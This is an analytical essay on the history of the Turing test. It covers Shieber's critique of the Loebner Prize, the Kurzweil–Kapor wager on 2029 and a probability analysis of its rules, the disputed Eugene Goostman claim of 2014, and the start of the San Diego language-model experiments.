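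The announcement would be wrong, because Leonardo had meanwhile been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. Shieber argued that this kind of progress doesn't make anyone jump higher. For centuries the useful work would have been in sciences whose results no flying contest could measure, while the heights recorded each year would have reflected the quality of the springs. He thought artificial intelligence was in the same position. If so, contest scores don't show how near success is, which undermines both Epstein's remark and the *San Jose Mercury News* headline "Computer fools half of human panel".

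Shieber did not think better rules would help either, because a test easy enough for existing programs could also be beaten with tricks. He had seen this at a series of conferences, sponsored by the American government, that tested programs on extracting information from texts. Entrants were moving towards simpler methods, such as spotting key words, because these scored well. He proposed instead that experts give an occasional award for a discovery that seemed important, even if it did not improve any program's conversation that year.

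The comparison with 1492 is the weak step in Shieber's argument. He could show that the programs of 1991 were poor, but not that artificial intelligence was closer to Leonardo's position than to Kremer's, because that depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. His best evidence was that researchers who worked on language stayed away. Discover (1992) reports more than 130 requests for application forms but, by Epstein's account, few entries beyond the six accepted.

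### Three replies

Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize*. He wanted to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without trying, and to measure the state of the art each year. He also described the prize as a social experiment to see whether one person's small effort could spur a whole field. He replied to the argument about springs that a dependable prize gives people time to study aerofoils, because there will be a contest whenever they finish. He added that a craze for springs might have had other benefits, such as better suspension for the mail coach that bruised Mozart on the way to Vienna in 1781.

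The contest's dependable date helps a patient inventor a little, but the inventor earns nothing from the prize in the meantime, while someone with better tricks wins money every year. Weintraub won four of the first five contests. Richard Wallace's ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, chose from a very long list of prepared answers and kept no memory of the conversation. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) calls it "Eliza on steroids". Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, described his methods in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997).

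Epstein defended the restrictions as a way to get started. He thought an open test would have been a disaster, and the committee meant to hold one only every five years or so until the programs improved. He told the *Guardian* that the committee had changed the test as Turing would have done. Shieber doubted this, because Turing chose conversation for its openness. Epstein is more convincing when he writes that the contest revealed as much about the judges' failings as about the computers'.

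Dennett had made a similar defence. He told Shieber not to expect the contest to teach anyone much about artificial intelligence for a long time, but thought it would teach something about social psychology. Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment, and that psychologists already had a large literature on how people behave when they communicate by computer. He was right, but the judges' mistakes about humans were still informative. At the third contest, in December 1993, eight journalists questioned three programs and five people. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* reports that five of the eight mistook one of the people for software. That person had claimed to oppose abortion, then to support its legality, and finally admitted to deceiving the judge for the sake of an argument. Judges evidently expect people to be consistent, even though people aren't always.

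Dennett suggested a qualifying round like the compulsory figures in ice skating, with dull but revealing exercises such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Only programs that did well would go on to the public conversation. Loebner refused, and wouldn't postpone the contest either, so Dennett and the committee resigned. Dennett wrote that passing the test required "too much Disney and not enough science". In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) denied micromanaging the contests but admitted that "rabid" was a fair description of his insistence on holding one every year.

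By 2018 the organisers had adopted something like Dennett's exercises. The British society that then ran the contest chose its finalists with twenty set questions. In the transcripts published by AISB (2018), one question described somebody who had to leave a film for the toilet "because it was too long" and asked what had been too long. One program answered, "ok, if you say so".

### Ten to twenty years, and after

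The organisers were less united than their forecast suggests. According to Epstein, most of the committee expected computers to lose an open test badly, "perhaps for decades to come". Loebner had 75 bronze medals made for the yearly winners.

In early 1992 Epstein told Discover that an unrestricted contest was at least three to five years away. The organisers dropped the topic rule in 1995, but there is little sign that the programs were ready, since Weintraub's won again. Doug Lenat, who was leading a project in Texas to type millions of everyday facts into a computer, was bolder. He expected his program to have ten million facts by 1994, after which it would learn by reading and be able to hold conversations. "If we do enter, we'd expect to win it", he said, but his program never won.

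At the Loebner contest at Dartmouth in January 2000, the programs rarely fooled the judges. The organisers' range began with the London contest of October 2001, which de Aenlle (2001) reported under the headline *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*. In 2008 a program called Elbot convinced three of twelve judges, one vote short of Turing's 30 per cent. No program had passed when the range ended in 2011.

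| Contest | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1991 | One topic, about seven minutes | Best program fooled five of ten judges |
| Dartmouth, 2000 | Any topic, verdict after five minutes | Judges 91 per cent correct |
| Reading, 2008 | Any topic, five minutes shared between a program and a human | Best program fooled three of twelve judges |
| Bletchley Park, 2015 | Any topic, about 25 minutes with a program and a human | No program fooled any judge |
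| Swansea, 2019 | Public visitors, no hidden humans | No Turing test held |

The results got worse over a quarter of a century, but the programs probably didn't. The results mostly reflect changes in the rules, because the organisers gave the judges more time and more freedom.

In 2015 the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, one of the judges, needed only two or three questions to spot each program. He asked about London house prices and slugs, and the programs tried to change the subject. The BBC (2015) reported that most experts expected no program to claim the $100,000 for at least another 25 years. Under the rules of that period, a program had to fool half the judges, and none ever did. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* puts a typical winner's score at about 30 out of 100 and the mark for "human enough" at 70.

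Loebner died in 2016 and the funding ended. The 2018 contest was the last with hidden humans. In September 2019, members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing they were programs. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) records a fifth win for Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku. Nobody ever won either of the two main prizes. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) describes them as $25,000 and a silver medal for a limited test, and $100,000 and a gold medal for a full one. For the gold, Loebner also required the program to handle sound and pictures.

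### Where the aerofoil came from

Five years after the contest in Swansea, interrogators in a five-minute, two-party test could not reliably tell the language model GPT-4 from a person. There was no sign of this in the contest's scores. Language models came out of research on predicting text, not from ALICE or Mitsuku. In 2017, Google researchers proposed the transformer, the network design that most language models use, for translating between languages. Mitsuku won its third Loebner Prize that year. Shieber had written that many small results in neighbouring fields might, at an unpredictable time, lead to a dramatic demonstration. This is a fair description of what happened and a better forecast than the organisers', although he gave no date.

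The contest is an imperfect test of his theory, however. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who judged it twice, told the BBC that the prize had little effect on language processing because few academics and none of the big technology companies took part. Sharkey partly blames Loebner, who was blunt and annoyed a lot of people. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered money to anyone who could get Loebner to abolish it. Sharkey thinks a high-profile contest among the big companies could still speed up development, as Formula One does for cars. A better-liked sponsor might have attracted stronger entrants in the 1990s, but they would have needed something better than stock answers to enter, which nobody had at the time.

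Shieber wanted more basic research into intelligent behaviour, but he was too hopeful about what it would contribute. Language models owe much of their success to larger networks, more text and more computing power. Their builders could follow their progress by measuring how well each model predicted text it hadn't seen. In 1992 an expert panel of the kind Shieber proposed might well have given its award to Lenat for his project to encode ten million facts.

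## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet 20,000 dollars on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, using a much harder version of the test than the Loebner contests. Kapor bet that none would. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that encourages long-term thinking, administers the wager and lists it as its first. The money will go to one of two charities named in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002): the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, or the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

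Before the bet, Kurzweil had asked the Loebner Prize committee to drop whimsical conversation, the topic Joseph Weintraub had won with, because he thought it too easy to simulate. He mentions an invitation to join the committee in *The virtual book revisited* (2024), a reprint of his *Library Journal* column from February 1993. The bet has no set topics, and Kurzweil (2014) recalls that he and Kapor needed months of dialogue to agree on the rules.

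### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

In 1990 Kurzweil's date was much vaguer. In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he distinguished between a computer arguably passing the full test by a disputed method and the point when no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass. He expected reports of disputed passes to begin between 2000 and 2009, with controversy for at least several decades afterwards. He placed the undisputed pass "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

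Kurzweil illustrated a disputed test result with an invented news story in which Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about artificial intelligence and had too little time. Kurzweil thought the technology of 1990 was close to fooling naive judges in a short test. In 1991, Weintraub's program fooled half its judges.

Kurzweil's estimates for hardware were more exact. In late 1992 he estimated that the brain was 150 million times faster than a computer that could simulate 128 million neural connections a second. Closing that gap takes about 27 doublings, so his prediction that machines would match the brain's processing power by 2019 fits one doubling a year. In the 1993 column he joked that he should have written 2020 "so as not to imply such precision".

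In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 book as expecting a pass "by the end of the 2020s", and he repeated the 2029 date at the technology conference COSM in 2019. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he correctly describes the prediction as consistent since 1999, although the range he gave in 1990 ended 41 years after 2029.

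Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also covers more than the bet does. Speaking to Science Friday about the 2024 book, he said his 1999 forecast covered both the Turing test and artificial general intelligence, a computer that can do anything a human can. He sees little difference between the two, because he thinks only a machine with fully human intelligence could pass a properly designed test. Someone who doubts this can accept his date for the test but not for general intelligence.

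### The rules and the committee

In each trial, three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours each, a total of 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials, so it requires at least 72 hours of interviews.

The computer must satisfy both of the bet's conditions. Under the verdict rule, at least two judges must call it human. Under the ranking rule, its median rank, from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. The median is the middle of the three ranks, so ranks of 2, 3 and 4 give a median of 3.

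*A Wager on the Turing Test* also requires judges and witnesses to be biological humans whose intelligence is not enhanced by any machine, whether a brain implant or an external computer. A judge therefore can't ask another program which candidate to believe, and a witness can't send a chatbot's replies.

Kurzweil and Kapor left much of the rest to a three-person committee. Each man takes a seat or names someone to fill it, and these two members choose a third to represent a middle position. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses the third member. The committee then picks the judges and witnesses and writes the detailed procedures.

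This gives the committee a lot of influence over the result, because the rules don't require expert judges. In his essay on why he will win, Kapor assumes "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one in his, so both men seem to have had an adversarial test in mind. But the rules would still allow the committee to choose three trusting people with no knowledge of chatbots.

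Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it. If the computer fails, he loses only the cost of the session, because the bet stays open until the deadline. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

### What the rules demand of a machine

Suppose each judge independently has a probability *p* of taking the computer for a human. The chance that it fools exactly two judges is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that it fools all three is *p*³. The chance of meeting the verdict rule in one trial is the sum of these, 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

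| Chance of fooling each judge | Meets the verdict rule in one trial | In all of three trials | In at least one of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials but did not plainly state how many the computer must pass. They defined a pass by the verdicts of three judges, and each trial has three judges, so on a literal reading one successful trial might be enough. A machine that fools each judge only 30 per cent of the time would then have a better than even chance of meeting the verdict rule in at least one trial, which is hard to reconcile with a test meant to detect human-level intelligence. If the computer must succeed in all three trials, even a machine with a 70 per cent chance against each judge would fail slightly more often than not. The committee will have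 to decide how many passes to require, preferably before anyone knows the scores.

The calculation also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. They probably won't be, since all three question the same machine and may notice the same flaw. If the three always agreed, the machine's chance in one trial would be *p*, which is 0.70 instead of 0.78 in the last row.

A machine that judges can't distinguish from the humans would still fail the ranking rule in about 44 per cent of trials, because its place in each ranking would be pure luck. If the four candidates have four different median ranks, the top two meet the rule and the bottom two don't, so the machine has an even chance. Ties improve its chances because it only has to equal two of the humans. Three judges can rank four candidates in 13,824 ways, and the machine meets the rule in 7,776 of them, or 56 per cent.

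The verdict rule may add nothing to the ranking rule. Suppose the judges know that there is one computer, and each labels only the candidate they rank lowest as the machine. The computer then fails the verdict rule only if at least two judges rank it last, which gives it a median rank of 1. Those two judges cannot also give a human a 1, so every human has a median above 1 and the computer fails the ranking rule too.

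The same perfectly human machine would pass all three trials of a session only 18 per cent of the time, at least two 59 per cent of the time and at least one 92 per cent of the time. Repeated sessions would help Kurzweil. With two early attempts and the final one, the machine's chance of passing all three trials in at least one session would rise to about 44 per cent.

A machine can improve its odds by seeming more human than the people it competes with. Only one candidate can have a median of 4, since each judge awards a single 4, so a computer with a median of 3 always meets the ranking rule. If each judge has an 80 per cent chance of placing it in the top two, it succeeds in about 90 per cent of trials. This is plausible, since Bradley's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (2026) identifies GPT-4.5 as the language model that won 73 per cent of the time in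 the San Diego experiments, though the judges there did not have two hours with it.

### Why Kurzweil expects to win

Kurzweil argued that a judge can quickly touch on every part of human knowledge by moving from current events to childhood memories to how something feels. He concluded that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those behind human intelligence, would enable a machine to pass the test. If so, the date of a pass depends on when machines will have enough computing power to match the brain and when engineers will know how to use it.

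For the hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

He expected ordinary silicon circuits to reach this figure before 2020. Transistors would shrink to a few atoms across within about fifteen years, but he thought another technology, probably three-dimensional chips, would then take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

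Kurzweil considered the software harder, and proposed to develop it by copying the brain's methods. He wrote that scientists had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that brain scanning was improving exponentially. He thought it conservative to expect that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would observe the brain from inside its capillaries. He predicted that engineers would understand the brain's principles of operation well within 30 years.

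Kurzweil argued that engineers could copy the brain despite its complexity. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The genome can't specify each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so most of the brain's complexity must come from experience of the world. Engineers would only have to reproduce a fairly compact starting design and then educate the machine, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine. Once the machine had mastered basic language, it could read all human literature and millions of websites far faster than a person.

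Kurzweil admitted that the machine, unlike the humans in the test, has to invent a human life and keep the details consistent, which most people can't do convincingly. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he adds that it will have to hide its abilities, because a candidate who instantly solves any mathematics problem is obviously a machine. He therefore expects that the first machine to pass will be well beyond human level in most fields.

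### Kapor's objections and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor agreed that the test covers everything people can talk about, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) granted that a computer might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, since these depend on recalling facts. He thought a computer was much less likely to match the way people connect ideas and imagine new ones.

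Kapor's main argument was that experience shapes what people think and say. People have bodies, live in physical surroundings, feel emotions and reflect on themselves. Computers, he argued, have no body, senses, feelings or awareness, so a determined judge could expose one by asking about the most human parts of life.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) replied that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but saw it as an ability of the brain that engineers could study like any other. He considered the hormone system, which Kapor had stressed, slow and simple by comparison. He also argued that because the judges see only what a candidate types, the machine has to talk like a conscious being whether or not it is one. He is right about this for the bet, so to sustain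 his objection, Kapor would have to explain why a lack of experience would show up in text.

Kurzweil expected his machine to learn by reading. Kapor argued that people learn mainly by doing, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and feelings is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down. In his view, a machine that had read a whole library would still lack that knowledge, and a judge would find it extremely well read but odd. The cognitive scientist Robert French had made a related argument in 1990.

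Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument and conceded that most experience is not book learning. He answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching huge numbers of human interactions on the web, as well as from reading.

Kapor also doubted that the brain is a computer. He wrote that scientists have often used the machines of their day as metaphors, such as the telephone switchboard for the brain, and later dropped them. In his view, Kurzweil was assuming that thinking is only information processing, when nobody knew whether it was. Kurzweil answered that the nervous system is large and intricate enough to explain human behaviour without an extra ingredient that machines can't have.

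Finally, Kapor pointed to the field's record of excessive optimism. In the 1980s, investors funded expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to specialised problems, and many of the companies building them failed. Kurzweil agreed that such programs were limited, but he expected future machines to recognise patterns and organise themselves instead of following rules.

### How the premises have fared

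Language models match neither Kurzweil's nor Kapor's account of machine intelligence, since they are trained to predict text, are not based on a scanned brain and have no body. Some of the two men's premises have proved much more accurate than others.

Kurzweil was broadly right about computing power. The fastest supercomputers exceeded 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2013. His 2024 book reports that the computing power a dollar could buy, after inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the eighteen years from 2005, doubling roughly every sixteen months. In 2002 he had said that the power of information technologies doubled every year, which would have meant a factor of about 260,000 over the same period. The actual growth was slower but still very large, and language models depend on it.

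Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from. Artificial neural networks are loosely inspired by biology, but their builders train them on text rather than copying the circuits of particular brain regions. The capillary scanners he expected by about 2027 played no part. If a language model wins him the bet, his date will have been right even though he based much of it on the wrong method.

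Kurzweil's broader expectations were more accurate than his plan. He foresaw self-organising systems that recognise patterns, and machines that read far more than any person could. But he expected a machine to learn basic language before it started reading, while language models learn language by reading.

This is also the main difficulty for Kapor. Language models learned from text about bodies and feelings without having either, and in short tests people have taken them for human. He may still be right that most knowledge is tacit. But a judge sees only text, and people have written a great deal about pain, hunger and embarrassment. A machine can learn from that writing what someone would probably type about a stubbed toe. Its lack of tacit knowledge matters only if a judge can think of a question that people answer from experience and that their writing doesn't help to answer. Kapor's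 essay gives no example of such a question.

His conclusion could still hold, because he was writing about a clever, hostile judge with two hours. Unlike an interrogator with five minutes, such a judge can return to an early answer, ask for the same story from another angle and compare small details. An invented life is much harder to keep up in such a conversation, as Kurzweil himself pointed out. Short tests show that a machine can make a convincing first impression without experience, but not whether that impression would last.

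According to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), models did better with a persona prompt that had them act as ordinary people than they did as polished assistants. This supports Kurzweil's view that a machine would have to hide its abilities. It also gives Kapor a little support, since a model's default manner resembles his well-read oddity, but changing that manner took only written instructions and no new experience of the world.

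Kurzweil's most vulnerable claim may be that no method simpler than those of human intelligence would be enough to pass the test. If a language model passed all the trials but still made mistakes in ordinary work that no competent person would make, Kurzweil would win the bet, but his reason for thinking the test important would look weak. Kapor could still maintain that the machine lacked something essential to human intelligence.

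### The bet in late 2026

Kurzweil refused to claim victory when contest organisers declared a chatbot a winner, according to Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims, much as he had in 1990.

In April 2026 the bet's page showed no result. By early December there was no public sign that an official session had been held or that either man had conceded, and Kapor appears to have made no recent public statement about the bet. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

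In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that Kurzweil stood by his decades-old forecast for around 2029. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, published that November, he said that putting language inside a machine had "already been done", but he didn't mention the bet. He has little reason to call a session early, because it would cost him money, later machines will probably be more convincing, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029 even if he never calls one.

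## Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent threshold

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test. According to the university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations, and Eugene Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges. Within days, some critics objected to the character and others to the 30 per cent threshold.

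### The trials of 2008 and 2012

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and his colleague Huma Shah ran the event. They had used the same threshold before, so they did not invent it to suit Goostman. In 2008 they designed the Loebner contest at Reading, with five programs and 24 judges. *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) describes how a few of the hidden pairs consisted of two humans or two programs, which the judges were not told, to check that they were paying attention. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) reported that no program had reached "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate".

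Shah, Warwick and colleagues held a larger trial at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, to find out whether the two-party or the three-party test was harder for a machine. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, they report that judges failed to identify the machine in 7 of 30 two-party tests and 8 of 60 three-party tests, and they conclude that the three-party test was harder. They may be right, but luck alone would produce a gap that large in about a quarter of such trials.

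Goostman won a Turing test contest in 2012 with 29 per cent, and Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported that it had nearly reached Turing's 30 per cent threshold. Shah's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) gives the exact figure as 29.17 per cent, which corresponds to seven verdicts out of 24. If that was the count, one more mistaken judge would have raised the score to 33 per cent, and the announcement that Goostman had passed would have come in 2012 instead of 2014.

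### Two days at the Royal Society

The 2014 tests took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June, the second day being the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes 150 three-party tests with 30 judges and five programs. Each judge took five tests, with a different program and human each time, so every judge questioned Goostman once. The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine. After five minutes they marked each member of the pair as human, machine or "unsure".

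The five minutes covered both conversations. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, estimated that a judge might average only four or five exchanges with each witness, partly because the system often responded slowly. Shieber, who had refereed the first Loebner contest, reported this estimate in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). The published transcripts support it, including one in which the judge sent the human witness only three messages.

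The judges had answered a public call. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, mention among them a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of artificial intelligence, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. The organisers asked the judges to keep their questions courteous, because the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers of English. Telling them this was reasonable, but it also made Goostman's persona as a foreign boy more believable.

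The human witnesses had no particular reason to try hard. In Turing's game, the second player is supposed to help the interrogator, but these witnesses were told to be themselves and not to give away personal information. Many of them typed much less than Goostman did.

### How the character worked

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and their colleagues created Goostman in 2001. Demchenko, who came from Odessa, wrote the character's backstory, which included a guinea pig and a hatred of Britney Spears. Veselov told The Calvert Journal (*Man vs machine*, 2014) that the program used predetermined answers, looked up some facts in an encyclopaedia and asked a question when it had no answer. He said in the university's announcement that they made Goostman a 13-year-old boy because a boy of that age can claim to know anything but isn't expected to know everything.

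Goostman's second language excused odd replies in much the same way. When one judge typed that she was very calm and asked if Goostman was too, the reply mentioned "the fact that you are very calm . . . are mine". This is ELIZA's method of repeating a remark with the pronouns swapped, and it went wrong halfway through. The sentence would look like a malfunction if an educated English adult had written it, but it looks like shaky grammar from a Ukrainian boy. The judge marked Goostman as a human who spoke English as a second language and the real woman in the other window as a machine.

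The transcripts suggest that the boy's age mattered less than his English. Goostman told only two of the ten judges it fooled that it was a boy. Six marked it as human, of whom four took it for a non-native speaker and two for a teenager. One thought it was an adult native speaker, so the character can't have done much to excuse its mistakes in that conversation.

Warwick and Shah give more of the credit to Goostman's questions. In all ten conversations it asked about the judge's job or home, which used up time and kept the judge on subjects where a stock reply would do. Its knowledge was limited and out of date. An interviewer for the broadcaster RFE/RL pointed out to Veselov that it still named Leonid Kuchma, who had left office in 2005, as president of Ukraine. Veselov replied that his team had not prepared the program for the test at all, because adding information was risky and new patterns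 might interfere with the old ones.

### Counting the mistakes

The university said that Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The results published a year later don't support this, because four of the ten judges had marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah counted them all the same, on the grounds that an unsure judge has not made the right identification. The share of mistaken judges depends heavily on the rule:

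| What counts as a mistake | Judges, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marking Goostman human and the human a machine | 2 | 7 per cent |
| Marking Goostman human | 6 | 20 per cent |
| Not marking Goostman a machine (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33 per cent |
| Failing to identify either or both witnesses | 13 | 43 per cent |

Turing's forecast is about how often interrogators identify the witnesses correctly. Read literally, there is a case for counting "unsure" as a failure to do so, and even for using the 43 per cent figure, which Warwick and Shah decided not to use. But Turing's interrogator has to say which witness is which, and at the Royal Society four judges marked both witnesses as human although they knew that one was a machine.

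Three judges rated Goostman as more human than the person it was up against, seven gave both the same mark, and twenty rated the person higher. If the judges had been forced to choose, Goostman would have won roughly 22 per cent of the comparisons (6.5 out of 30, splitting the ties evenly), which is also below the forecast's 30 per cent.

Thirty games is also a very small sample. A program that fools a quarter of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five.

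Goostman was not the first program to exceed 30 per cent. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011) reported that a chatbot called Cleverbot had done so at a festival in Guwahati, India, where 30 volunteers each typed for four minutes to a single hidden partner. Shah (2016), in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*, gives the result as 59.3 per cent human on 1,334 votes, so most of the votes must have come from onlookers. Cleverbot came last of the five programs at the Royal Society, where it fooled two of the thirty judges. Warwick's answer to such earlier claims was that a true test leaves the conversation unrestricted and that his event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any other. These are fair reasons to prefer his trial to the one in Guwahati, but they also imply that 30 per cent means little unless the conditions are specified.

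### Forecast or criterion?

The organisers took their threshold from Turing's forecast for about the year 2000. He wrote that after five minutes an average interrogator would have no more than a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". Warwick and Shah restate this as a rule that a machine must cause wrong identifications more than 30 per cent of the time to pass the test.

Their critics point to an earlier passage, where Turing asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's place, and whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often when the game is played like this" as when a man and a woman play it. He says these questions "replace our original", which was whether machines can think.

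Copeland argued in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken a prediction for a criterion. He added that Turing later said success was at least a hundred years away, and so can't have regarded the level he expected by 2000 as a pass. Proudfoot agrees in IEEE Spectrum that Goostman did not pass. Their reading is now fairly standard. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), for example, states in passing that the 70 per cent figure belongs to a separate prediction.

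The wording favours Copeland. Turing introduced the 70 per cent figure with "I believe that in about fifty years' time", so the sentence predicts what programmers would manage by then and does not set a pass mark. The question about the man and the woman serves as a criterion because Turing said he was putting it in place of "Can machines think?" Copeland's argument from the later date is less secure, because Turing may simply have become less confident.

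The organisers' reading has some appeal because the forecast contains the only percentage and the only time limit that Turing attached to the game, and an experimenter needs both. But Copeland's criterion requires man-and-woman games, which nobody ran in 2014. If the men in such games had fooled those judges ten times in thirty, Goostman would have equalled them. By that criterion, the organisers therefore had no grounds for announcing a pass, although we can't conclude that Goostman failed either.

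Some critics set a stricter standard than either passage does. Shieber held that judges must do no better than chance, and noted that they had correctly identified Goostman almost 70 per cent of the time. He also thought one could argue that ELIZA had fulfilled Turing's forecast decades early. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad demanded a machine that nobody could tell from a real pen-pal over a lifetime, and cited Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be absurd. But Turing was dismissing a survey of how people use the word "think", and his own test depends on how often interrogators are wrong.

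### Was the character a trick?

Joseph Bonneau, a technology researcher at Princeton, called Eugene's age and nationality a big loophole. Knibbs quotes him in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* as arguing that it would be just as easy to pass as an infant, or as someone who speaks only Bengali to judges who speak only English. He thought a machine should have to imitate a literate adult with no language barrier. Warwick replied that Turing never required an adult or a native speaker. HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough* countered with the example of a chatbot that poses as a three-year-old and talks only in baby talk.

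Turing's rules, at least, support Warwick here. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot, who denies that Goostman passed, accepts that these tricks include pretending to be a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture. Experimenters who later tested language models also used persona prompts to give them characters to play.

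Still, the tricks Turing described hide a machine's abilities, as when it pauses and then gets a sum wrong, whereas Goostman's character hid the program's limitations. The rules don't distinguish between the two, but the difference affects what a success would show about the machine. A judge learns less from a character who could be expected to say fewer things, and the three-year-old is the extreme case.

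A ban on characters would be hard to draft, and Veselov had a point when he said that adults don't know everything either. It would be simpler to choose human witnesses who fit the character. A real 13-year-old from Odessa might know nothing about British television, but he could answer the questions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put to Goostman in a conversation reproduced in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*. Asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, Goostman said it couldn't make a choice right now. Asked how many legs a camel has, it said somewhere between two and four, "Maybe, three?", and it later gave the same answer for an ant. Neither youth nor poor English excuses these answers, and a judge who was also talking to a real boy would have noticed the difference. Few judges at the Royal Society asked questions like these.

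### Kurzweil's refusal

People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet with Kapor. Kurzweil (2014) declined the congratulations in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*. He disputed Warwick's description of the conversations as unrestricted, because the persona of a child who speaks English as a second language is "effectively a restriction". He also thought a program was very likely to fool naive judges in five minutes, whereas the rules of his bet give each judge two hours with each candidate.

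Kurzweil had tried Goostman himself. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. It replied "Not too many", said it had forgotten the exact number, and asked where he lived. It kept asking after he told it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that when the Long Now Foundation asked Kapor whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he answered "Not at all".

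By the organisers' count, Goostman reached the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast fourteen years later than he had predicted. Most of the judges were not experts, each conversation lasted only a few messages, and the program's character gave it an excuse for every failure. Turing had expected that playing the imitation game this well would take either decades of programming or a machine that learned as a child does. Goostman did it with stock answers and a well-designed character, so reaching 30 per cent is poor evidence of the abilities Turing had in mind. Veselov did not claim those abilities for his program, telling RFE/RL that it had passed as a "literary and psychological creation" and was more of an entertainment technology than a historic step in artificial intelligence.

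## The San Diego experiments with language models

Eugene Goostman's character gave people a reason to excuse the program's limitations. In 2023 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began giving language models similar characters. Their models also played a young person with shaky spelling, but largely because a language model knows too much and writes too well to pass for an ordinary stranger. Over the next three years they moved from a public game on a website to controlled experiments, and from the two-party test to the three-party test.

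### Two-party tests of GPT-4

Anyone who found the website could play the first version. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analysed 4,730 games of up to five minutes. The games used 45 artificial witnesses, each pairing OpenAI's GPT-4 or its older GPT-3.5 with a prompt and a setting for how random the replies were. A selection rule gave the more successful witnesses more games.

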